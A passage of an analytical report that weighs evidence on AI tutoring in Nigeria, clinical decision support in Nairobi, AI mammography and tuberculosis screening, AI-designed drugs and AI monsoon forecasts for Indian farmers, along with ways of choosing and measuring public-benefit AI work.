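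At the end, pupils who had been offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Part of the test covered AI and computers, which these pupils had just spent six weeks using, but their gain in English alone was still 0.23, enough to reach the 59th percentile. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. These effects are large compared with the median gain in education trials in poorer countries, which is about 0.10.

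The comparison included all winners who took the final test, even those who had rarely come to the sessions. Average attendance was 72%, and the missed sessions lowered the measured effect, as they should in an estimate of what a programme delivers. But we can't work out from an average effect how many pupils gained, because it could be the same whether a few learned a great deal or nearly all learned a little.

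The trial also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra study time. Winners had up to 18 hours of supervised English that the others did not, and a human-led homework club might have helped too. The Decoder reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was similarly cautious, noting that the project was short and small and that the teachers probably mattered a lot.

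Another weakness is that only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test. If weak pupils were more likely to skip it in one group than in the other, the comparison would be unfair. De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways and still found a benefit. They also recalculated the result leaving out one school at a time. Without the largest school, which supplied a third of the pupils, the effect fell from 0.31 to 0.16 and was only weakly significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample, which would make the estimate less certain but doesn't explain why it halved. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who checked the study for the World Bank, reran the code and reproduced every table and chart. Their check rules out calculation errors but not bias from the missing pupils.

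The study claims that six weeks of tutoring produced as much learning as 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary school. *Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies*, an online review, traces such figures to an estimate that a school year in low- and middle-income countries raises literacy by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. Dividing 0.31 by those numbers gives 1.5 to 2 years, while the English result alone would give 1.1 to 1.5. The gain seems large partly because students in these countries learn so little in a year of ordinary school.

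De Simone and colleagues estimate the benefit at 3.2 years of schooling per $100, which makes the programme one of the cheapest ways known to improve learning. Copilot was free to use, so that figure leaves out what Microsoft spent running it, and the programme would be less cost-effective if Microsoft began to charge.

They also estimate that each extra day of attendance added about 0.03 standard deviations, and project a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations over a full school year. This assumes that pupils keep learning at the same rate for 36 weeks, which a six-week trial cannot show. The projection also looks implausible compared with the results of human tutoring. A famous 1984 study found that one-to-one tutoring raised scores by two standard deviations, but later studies have found about 0.5 on average, according to *Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies*.

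### Giving researchers different targets

A trial shows whether a finished tool works, but by then developers have already decided what to build. Many of those decisions depend on *benchmarks*, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. A high score makes it easier to publish a paper or win a grant. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of a US think tank, argued in a 2025 report that new benchmarks could therefore direct research towards public needs.

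Aspen Digital looked for neglected needs among the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030. It asked which goals the public cares about most, which are furthest behind schedule, where AI could be useful and where few people are working on it. Hunger stood out, and it came first in a 2021 poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries. About 733 million people, or one in 11, were hungry in 2023. Yet only 3.6% of 13,592 AI projects in a database organised by goal concerned hunger, compared with about 25% for health. Aspen Digital plans to ask food experts about their biggest obstacles, then work with them and AI researchers to decide what new benchmarks should measure. Developers would compete to write the benchmarks.

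The project count is weak evidence of neglect, because it gives a student's prototype the same weight as a national programme. Aspen Digital's test of usefulness also partly works against its own aim. It relied on published evidence that AI can help with a goal, so a field that researchers have ignored will tend to look unpromising. Gender equality scored low partly because little such evidence existed.

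The Regulatory Review's *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI* proposes a single prominent test of whether AI can solve public problems. Its author, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, chose the name as a response to Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark whose title he finds ominous. His sample tasks include detecting an eye disease caused by diabetes with over 95% accuracy, designing three new antibiotics within a year, and predicting flash floods six hours ahead with 90% accuracy. An independent consortium would choose and update the tasks, and expert panels would judge some of the results. Frazier thinks complex, real-world tasks would be harder to game than narrow technical ones.

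How well a task measures benefit depends on its details. If only 4% of the people screened have the eye disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 96% accurate and helps nobody. Even a good program prevents blindness only if patients can get treatment. Frazier's education task comes much closer to measuring benefit, because it requires pupils to advance two grade levels on average. He also wants the exam to produce good news about AI regularly, and suggests that AI companies might help pay for it. The desire for good news and the company funding would both give the organisers a reason to set easy tasks.

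Cuéllar and colleagues, who include computer scientists from universities and industry, propose 18 milestones, with a prize of at least $1 million for each. One is a scientific breakthrough that advances the Sustainable Development Goals, and another is AI that demonstrably makes government decisions fairer. They list 18 earlier prizes of this kind. Organisers had awarded 12 of them in full, usually within about three years. A prize can therefore get something invented, but it doesn't pay anyone to distribute the invention afterwards.

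Their advice on evidence is more useful than the prizes. They want randomised trials or similarly strong methods wherever mistakes could seriously hurt people, followed by monitoring after release. For low-risk products such as programming tools, they would accept weaker studies and market feedback. A benchmark can help researchers choose what to build, and trials and monitoring show whether the result helped anyone.

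### Four questions for choosing a field

Before funding a project, somebody has to choose between fields as different as malaria and schooling. Four questions cover most of what matters:

- **Size:** How many people does the problem affect, and how badly?
- **What AI adds:** How much of the problem would better analysis, prediction or invention solve?
- **Neglect:** How much money and effort does the problem already receive?
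- **Delivery:** Can somebody get the result to the people who need it?

A field needs a reasonable answer to all four. AI may help a great deal in the search for a drug, but patients gain nothing if no clinic can supply it. Neglect matters because the first money spent in a field usually achieves more than later money. Suppose that each doubling of spending brings the same amount of progress. An extra $10 million would double a $10 million budget but raise a $1 billion budget by only 1%, so it would buy about 70 times as much progress in the smaller field.

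People skip the second question most often. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares extra intelligence to extra pilots, who are little use to an air force that has run out of planes. Extra intelligence may also be little use where data is scarce, experiments take years, a system is too chaotic to predict, or laws and habits stand in the way. Amodei expects large gains in biology because he thinks that a handful of discoveries drive most of its progress and that people could often have made them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He guesses that enough additional talent could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, though the resulting treatments would still need clinical trials.

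Hunger shows why a neglected problem isn't automatically a good choice. Wars have pushed up food prices, and better AI models can't end wars. Aspen Digital also cites a 2024 UN survey in which 42% of the experts from poorer countries expected AI never to bring major progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. AI has improved greatly since then, but people close to the problems may still see obstacles that AI developers don't. The case for working on hunger depends on finding parts of the problem where better information changes what people can do, as forecasts can for farmers.

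### What others have chosen

Amodei picks five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He chose them for their potential to improve human life directly, and left out robotics, manufacturing and energy. India's AI summit in February 2026 had a broader agenda that included science, skills, social inclusion and wider access to AI resources. The summit therefore treated spreading AI as an area of work, whereas Amodei started from the problems that AI might solve.

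In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity behind OpenAI, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for curing diseases, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and "AI resilience", which includes protection against biological threats and unsafe models. The promise appeared in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, a note by its chair, Bret Taylor. The foundation has since described work with charities and other civil society groups as another main area.

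Amodei's and the Foundation's plans both feature health prominently, and neither gives hunger its own heading. This fits Aspen Digital's finding that AI projects cluster in health. The reason could be that AI has more to add in health, or that the people making the plans know more about medicine than about farming. Amodei trained in biology and neuroscience and says he is only an informed amateur in development economics.

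The Foundation's grants fare differently on the four questions. Alzheimer's disease is clearly a large problem, affecting some 40 million people according to Cuéllar and colleagues. It is harder to call neglected, since drug companies can already expect to earn a fortune from a good treatment. Open medical data has a better claim to being neglected. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them, and announce over $125 million for scientific datasets that any researcher could use.

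One of the data projects is a good idea that has proved hard to carry out. The charity 1Day Sooner received $500,000 to buy the records of failed biotechnology companies, which could teach an AI system how drug approval works. It had acquired three datasets by September, but two other bids had failed that year, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*. Entrevue also reports that the Foundation's largest grant to that date, $100 million, went to an organisation that helps people get treatment for hepatitis C. Good drugs for the disease already exist, so the grant depends very little on AI. That doesn't count against the grant, because money from AI may sometimes help people more than AI itself does.

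### What the totals leave out

Critics of measurement worry that people will chase whatever is easiest to count. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* points to websites that measured clicks and became very good at keeping people hooked. A company can automatically record how long people spend on its site, but finding out whether its product has improved their friendships takes careful interviews. The Gradient suggests that language models could conduct these interviews cheaply. Someone independent would need to check the results, because otherwise companies would be using AI to certify that their own AI does good.

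Measuring too early causes a similar problem. De Simone and colleagues cite a study in Türkiye which found that chatbots could improve pupils' mathematics but could harm their learning in the long run if pupils relied on them too much. A test during the course might have mistaken that reliance for learning. Measuring several outcomes, including some much later, would catch more of these failures, although a funder with one budget must still decide how much each outcome matters.

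Totals can also hide who gains. The Nigerian programme helped pupils at every level, but it helped richer pupils and those with better marks more, and it ran only in schools that already had computer labs. It could therefore raise the average while widening the gaps between pupils. Cuéllar and colleagues recommend checking results separately for different groups, which would at least reveal this. Income weights would help when the gains are in money, but in any weighted total, a large enough benefit to many people can still outweigh the ruin of a few.

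London and Heidari take a capability approach, which treats benefit as what a person manages to do and be. They think each person is entitled to a minimum in several separate areas of life, such as health, bodily safety, relationships and control over their surroundings, and they reject measuring benefit as a single total. In their view, an AI system must not push anyone below those minimums, however much it helps others. It must also leave people able to live in the ways they most value, or in ways they would consider at least as good.

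London and Heidari define benefit more strictly than a count of satisfied users would. They call a benefit *weak* if it only adds an option, such as a smart speaker that plays music without a phone. A *meaningful* benefit improves someone's basic capabilities or advances the plans that matter to them.

Their approach often cannot rank two outcomes. One life is better than another only if it is at least as good by every one of the person's goals and better by at least one. A new job that raises someone's career from 3 to 5 out of 10 without affecting their family life is an improvement. If it also lowers their family life from 5 to 3, neither option ranks above the other, and the person has to choose. That is reasonable for someone planning their own life, but a charity choosing between Tool A and Tool B still needs a way to compare them. The approach works better as a limit on what a funder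 may do to people than as a way to divide a budget.

That limit matters most when someone helps people without asking them. London and Heidari mention an older woman whose children install a surveillance device in her home. If the device called for help after a fall, it could avert DALYs even though she hated it. They accept overriding a competent adult's choice only under four conditions: the helper knows what the person would choose if well informed; the person lacks a fact that would change their mind; the helper has no chance to tell them; and the interference does no more harm than the mistake would. Pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train can meet all four. The children fail the third, because they could have asked their mother.

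A dominant AI system that controlled everyone's diet, sleep and travel might avert more disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) than any charity. It would still be a bad outcome, because people would have no choice in these matters. But DALYs measure only health, so someone who judged AI by DALYs alone would have no reason to object.

A funder can lose some control by asking people. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants to 163 American nonprofits, which may use any AI tool they like or none. This gives local groups a real choice, although the Foundation still decided which kinds of work to support. The people those groups serve have a say only if the groups consult them.

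## Health

Programmes that aim to make AI useful to people often start with health. Illness does enormous harm in every country, and health workers largely agree on how to measure that harm, using deaths, recoveries or disability-adjusted life years. Medicine has also long used randomised trials, so funders can find out whether a tool helps patients before they pay to spread it.

AI could help health workers give better care with existing treatments, or help researchers invent new ones, which take years to reach patients. Better care matters most where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the average OECD country, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They also report that in poorer countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among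 people who had already reached the health system. Better care with existing treatments might have saved many of them.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who treats people of every age for almost anything after three years of medical training and a year's internship. In early 2025, Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the officer's notes during the visit, though the officer still makes every decision. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore, and a red alert blocks the screen until the officer has read it.

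*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult at 15 of Penda's clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the researchers compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of them. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%.

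These are large improvements, but the doctors rated only the patients' records. A tool that prompts clinicians to write more down can improve the record even if the patient receives the same care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors on the panel and took part in the analysis.

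Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial at all 16 clinics that measured patients' health directly. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

The officers without AI did slightly better in the raw figures, but the two groups had a different mix of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the other group's. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that patients benefited.

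The trial could have missed a small benefit. About 98% of patients did well in both groups, which left little room for improvement. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions might have required more than 100,000 patients. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Running the model cost four cents per patient. If the best estimate is right, each failure avoided would cost about $8, before counting software, training and support, and the benefit would be well worth having.

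As in the earlier study, the records improved. Reviewers of 2,000 records were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI. But Agweyu and colleagues found no improvement in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reported the lack of a significant change in patients' health below its headline, so someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that patients had recovered more often.

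Most earlier evidence was less closely tied to patient care. Sautmann and Schwartz (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, note that language models had matched general doctors on written tests and simulated patients, and that researchers usually judged the models' performance after the fact. The Nairobi trial shows why such results are a poor guide to benefit, since a model can give the right answer, and even improve what clinicians write, without making a measurable difference to patients.

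### Reading scans

AI has had clearer success with the narrower task of reading scans. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to one in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, and the AI marked suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading and that screening found 29% more cancers.

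Some cancers would never have harmed anyone, so finding more of them is not automatically a benefit. The trial therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which tend to be aggressive and which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers. But the researchers had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and they did.

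Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. It is calculated as

*sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)*

Lund University counted 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of about 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the 65 other cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Two years of follow-up is too short to determine how many belong to each group.

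The proportion of healthy women whose result was clear stayed at 98.5%, so screening with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial did not record ethnicity or assess cost-effectiveness and long-term outcomes. MASAI measured cancers detected and missed, and nobody yet knows whether AI reduced deaths. It is much more certain that AI reduced the time radiologists spent, which is a benefit in a country that is short of them.

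AI can also read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year, many of them in places with few radiologists. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended such software as an alternative to a human reader when screening people aged 15 or over. The software gives each X-ray a score, and people who score above a chosen threshold then have a laboratory test, usually of sputum. The X-ray alone cannot confirm the disease, because old scars and other lung conditions can look similar.

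Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, ten of whom have tuberculosis. A program that flags 90% of those with the disease and clears 70% of those without it would flag nine sick people and 297 healthy ones. The clinic would need 306 laboratory tests instead of 1,000 and would miss one case. That could save a lot of money, but about 97% of the people flagged would be healthy, so the clinic still needs a working laboratory. Studies of this software mostly measure detection, but patients recover only if they get the laboratory test and then take medicines for several months.

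### A drug from target to trial

Inventing a treatment takes a long time and usually fails. Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), is among the best-documented attempts to invent one with AI. IPF scars the lungs of about five million people worldwide, who typically live three to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not stop it.

A drug needs a target, usually a protein whose activity it changes. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Insilico Medicine chose one for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Its software ranked possible targets by combining data on patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers had set it to consider only certain proteins, mainly enzymes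 called kinases, and to favour targets that were new and that a small molecule could reach. TNIK, a kinase, ranked first. The company had tested the general method by training the software on data from before a certain date and checking whether it picked targets that drug companies pursued later.

A second AI system designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK and block its activity. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The first molecules attached to TNIK well but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. After further design work, the team arrived at rentosertib, which reduced scarring in mice and rats. The team went from choosing the target to having a molecule ready for formal safety testing in about 18 months.

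Ren and colleagues cite earlier work connecting TNIK with several processes that drive scarring, but the idea of treating IPF by blocking TNIK was new. Zuojun Xu, who led the later trials in patients, went too far in saying that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

Phase 1 human trials test mainly whether a drug is safe and how the body handles it, phase 2 trials look for early signs that it works, and phase 3 trials test it on more patients. Rentosertib passed a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers. The phase 2a trial gave 71 IPF patients at 22 Chinese centres a placebo or one of several doses of the drug for 12 weeks. It measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from the hospital that led the trial, reports that capacity rose by 98.4 ml on average at the highest dose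 and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo.

A gain is encouraging in a disease that normally gets steadily worse, but the 71 patients were divided among several groups, so a few unusual results could change an average considerably. Side effects included diarrhoea and abnormal liver tests, although AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar overall rates of adverse events in every group, including placebo. Unlike the rating of records in Nairobi, the trial measured patients' health, but with so few patients and only 12 weeks, it could not show whether they would live longer.

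The phase 3 trial treated its first patient in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and treat them for 52 weeks, to test whether the drug slows the decline in their lung capacity. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well. AI has not shortened these steps. Hospitals still have to find patients, the patients have to take the drug for a year, and regulators have to examine the results.

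Insilico Medicine says in *AI Meets IPF* that it now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a molecule for trials, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. If so, AI cuts one and a half to three years from a process that can last more than a decade. The financial benefit may matter more than the time saved, because a company that works faster can try more ideas.

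### Why most candidates still fail

Faster drug development helps patients only if the drugs work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an analysis in which molecules from companies built around AI succeeded 80–90% of the time in phase 1 trials but only about 40% of the time in phase 2. The usual success rate is 40–65% in phase 1, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, and 40% in phase 2.

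The likely explanation is that the phases test different things. Success in phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that people can tolerate. Success in phase 2 also depends on the biology of the disease, because blocking the target has to help patients. AI may have improved the molecules without improving the choice of targets. If the phase 1 rate rises from 50% to 85% and the phase 2 rate stays at 40%, the share of drugs that pass both rises from 20% to 34%. That is a substantial gain, but about two in three drugs would still fail before phase 3.

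Even the better phase 1 success rate may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites critics who point out that most AI companies have worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The sample is also small, about 60 to 75 molecules, most of which were still in trials. Rentosertib is a more demanding test of AI because software helped choose an unfamiliar target. One success in phase 3 would be good news for people with IPF, but it would be little evidence of how often such choices turn out well.

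Other AI-assisted drugs have disappointed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion Pharmaceuticals found that its drug REC-994 had only limited efficacy, and that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach would not work well. Such failures are normal in the industry and do not show that AI is useless, but they do show that using AI to develop a drug is no reason to expect the drug to work.

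### Where a correct answer stops helping

An effective treatment helps only the patients who can get it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that AI Consult led Njeri, a clinician at Penda, to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medicines. The AI's warning was useful because Njeri acted on it, a specialist was available and the family could get the medicines.

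If each step depends on the one before, the share of patients who benefit is roughly

*correct diagnosis × staff act on it × patient gets the medicine × patient completes the treatment*

Suppose that clinicians diagnose 70% of patients correctly and act on 80% of those diagnoses, that 60% of those patients get the medicine, and that 60% of those complete the treatment. About 20% of patients benefit. If AI raises correct diagnoses to 90%, that share rises only to 26%. If instead the share who get the medicine rose from 60% to 80%, 27% would benefit. These numbers are invented, but the studies at Penda show real losses at several steps.

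**Diagnosis.** The model works only from what the clinician types, so it can prompt the clinician to take a missing temperature but cannot measure it. Early versions of AI Consult sometimes called for tests that Penda did not offer, so Penda's staff had to rewrite the instructions to fit the clinics' equipment.

Advice also has to arrive while the clinician can still use it. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and would have found it awkward to change. Some clinicians wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect medicines. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it became too slow, and engineers had to rebuild it to answer in about three seconds.

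Even prompt, correct advice often had little effect. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions were unjustified. During the 2025 study, Penda had coached clinicians, appointed a colleague in each clinic to promote the tool and shown people how they ranked against their peers. The trial added no such incentives, which may be one reason it found less benefit.

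Penda's clinics have their own laboratories and pharmacies, which many clinics in poorer countries lack. Patients still paid cash for about 44% of the visits in the 2025 study, and a correct prescription does not help a patient who cannot afford the medicine. A tool that works at Penda may do less in a rural clinic that has run out of medicines. But it might also do more there, because Penda's standards were already high and left fewer mistakes to correct.

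**Follow-up.** In the AI group, officers classified 1,447 patients as at risk of diabetes, but only 74 had a test. Of 132 patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 23 started treatment. Some of the others may have had good reasons to wait, since doctors often confirm high blood pressure at a second visit. But a warning about a long-term disease is of little use if the patient never comes back. For patients who do come back, a 14-day trial would be too short to show most of the benefit.

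**Trust.** Patients at Penda never saw the AI and were equally satisfied with or without it. Clinicians' trust was the harder problem, because too little or too much can hurt patients. A clinician who ignores every alert gains nothing from the tool, and one who obeys every alert would also follow the 4% that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate. Agweyu and colleagues also worry that clinicians who rely on AI for years may lose their own skills. More encouragingly, Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in the AI group that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, perhaps because clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes.

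Fewer patients are lost to follow-up in Swedish breast screening. The health service already invites women, calls them back after a suspicious result and treats those who have cancer. The AI only had to improve one step in a working system, which probably explains much of its success. Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* argues that AI could help close a gap in care at African clinics but is still far from doing so.

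### Whether any of this needed one dominant system

None of these gains depended on a single system or controller. Each Swedish region can add screening software to its existing computer systems, and Insilico competes with many other drug companies. Penda designed AI Consult so that GPT-4o could be replaced with another model. Penda still depends on outside suppliers for now, and OpenAI could raise its prices or withdraw the model. A second supplier or an open-weight model would reduce that risk.

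A central authority might make research easier by combining records and recruiting patients on a huge scale, which could have helped the Nairobi trial. But MASAI recruited about 106,000 women through an ordinary national screening programme. A health service or a group of cooperating hospitals can run a trial of that size without controlling anything else.

A more capable AI, which need not be a dominant one, would probably have helped only a little at Penda. A perfect model would have fixed the 8% of red alerts that experts rated neutral or worse, but officers did not fully follow 80% of all red alerts. This comparison leaves out problems for which the model never raised an alert, some of which a better model might catch. Still, Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models partly because clinicians needed a quick answer. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, conclude that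 putting AI to use in clinics is now a bigger obstacle than model quality.

Drug discovery has more to gain from greater capability, since most candidates fail because researchers don't understand the disease well enough. An AI system that raised the phase 2 success rate from 40% to 80% would double the number of drugs reaching phase 3 from the same number of trials. This is the best health argument for building more powerful AI, and people who expect superintelligence to find cures rely on these gains. But many competing laboratories could use the system, so this is an argument for more capable AI, not for putting it under a single controller. One drug in five would still fail in phase 2, and researchers would have to treat patients and wait for results to learn which.

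## Food, water and energy

Food, water and energy raise the issue of control more directly than medicine does, because giving more to one person often leaves less for another. AI can help by predicting rain, floods or demand for electricity, so that people waste less. Some people expect that a powerful enough AI would manage these resources better than millions of farmers, firms and households deciding separately.

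### Predicting the monsoon

Much of India's farmland depends on a single rainy season of about four months. A farmer who plants as soon as steady rain begins gets a long growing season, but seed planted before a dry spell may never germinate. The India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, forecasts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south. That date is a poor guide to when steady rain will start elsewhere in India.

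In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly messages with AI-based forecasts of when continuous rain would start in their area. To test models for the programme, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues compared six AI models and one conventional, physics-based model on the monsoons of 2019 to 2024 (*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, 2026). In central India, most models' forecasts for the next 15 days were about two days closer to the true date than the historical average was. For 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than the average.

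The conventional model was among the better ones, so AI's main advantage was its lower cost. According to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), traditional forecasting may need hundreds of millions of dollars of infrastructure, whereas some AI models run on a desktop computer. The Commission's secretariat is at the University of Chicago, whose researchers helped run the Indian programme.

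The historical average is also too easy a standard to beat, as Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. A farmer who has seen no steady rain by late June knows that it is still to come, and can work out that

*chance it starts next week = share of past years in which it started that week / share of past years in which it started after today*

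Based on the historical record, continuous rain in one area has a 9% chance of starting in the week after 26 June. But it starts after 26 June in only a little over 21% of years, so a farmer still waiting on that date has a 42% chance of seeing it start within a week. Judged against this updated estimate, the AI models' forecasts alone weren't good enough to send out more than a week ahead.

Aitken and colleagues therefore combined two AI models with the farmer's calculation, using 124 years of rain-gauge records. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability it gave and what happened. On the monsoons of 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast's error for the coming week was about 15% smaller than the waiting farmer's. The improvement was smaller at longer range but lasted to four weeks.

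In 2025, the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, and the Innovation Commission reports that farmers had no other warning of it. But each forecast covered an area roughly 200 km across. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, continuous rain had begun before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues left late forecasts like these out of their accuracy figures.

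The India Meteorological Department (IMD) launched its own weekly AI forecasts before the 2026 monsoon. They cover 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts), with a stated error of four days, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India*.

### What farmers do with a forecast

A forecast helps farmers only if it leads them to change their plans for the better. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes a randomised trial of this in the state of Telangana in 2022. Researchers gave a forecast to households in 100 villages about 40 days before the monsoon, insurance to households in another 50, and neither to households in a further 100. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, not from the 2025 AI system, so the trial shows what an accurate forecast can do for farmers regardless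 of its source.

*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports how farmers responded to a forecast of an average monsoon. It was good news for farmers who had expected a late monsoon, and they planted 21% more land than similar farmers in the comparison villages. Those who had expected an early one planted 22% less. Insurance was less useful because it mainly encouraged over-optimistic farmers to invest more, when an accurate forecast would have led them to cut back.

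The effect on incomes is less certain, partly because severe floods hit the area that year. Profits seemed to rise by about $493 among farmers who got good news and fall by $341 among those who got bad news, but both estimates are imprecise. Some farmers in the second group seem to have shifted their effort to other businesses. Across all the households that received the forecast, food consumption per person was 7% higher, or roughly 93 cents a month. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth says on its website that early forecasts "nearly doubled" farmers' annual incomes, a much larger effect than any J-PAL reports.

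Farmers elsewhere have also acted on forecasts. The Innovation Commission counts six rigorous trials that looked at whether farmers changed their behaviour, and in five they did. In the sixth, in Maharashtra, farmers received up to a hundred messages a month about prices, crops and weather, and may have stopped reading them. Four trials found gains of between $5 and $141 per farmer. The Indian programme cost about 2.7 cents per farmer, or roughly $1 million in all. It was worth funding even without proof that it worked, because it would cover its cost if one recipient in 185 gained $5.

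There is still little evidence of what the 2025 messages did. In phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31–52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions, according to Asia Insurance Post's *AI-based monsoon forecasting scheme implemented* (2025). The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their plans every year anyway. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised trial in Odisha, in which farmers in 57 blocks got voice calls and text messages, while those in 61 blocks got only the texts. Because both groups got the texts, the trial can show only what the calls added. PxD, a nonprofit that worked on the programme, lists the trial as completed but has posted no results. Harigaya (2025), in *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, registered the trial's planned outcomes in October, two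 months after the first survey, which weakens the safeguard against picking favourable results.

Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions, and that profits can mislead. A cautious farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed with lower average yields. Profits may fall, yet the farmer is better off because the family is less likely to be ruined. This is a good reason not to dismiss the Telangana forecast just because one group earned less from its crops. But a change in decisions is evidence of a benefit only if farmers understand the forecast. Someone who mistook a 30% chance of rain for a promise would change their plans too. Food consumption and savings are therefore worth measuring as well, even though they take longer to measure and vary for many other reasons.

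### Flood warnings and irrigation

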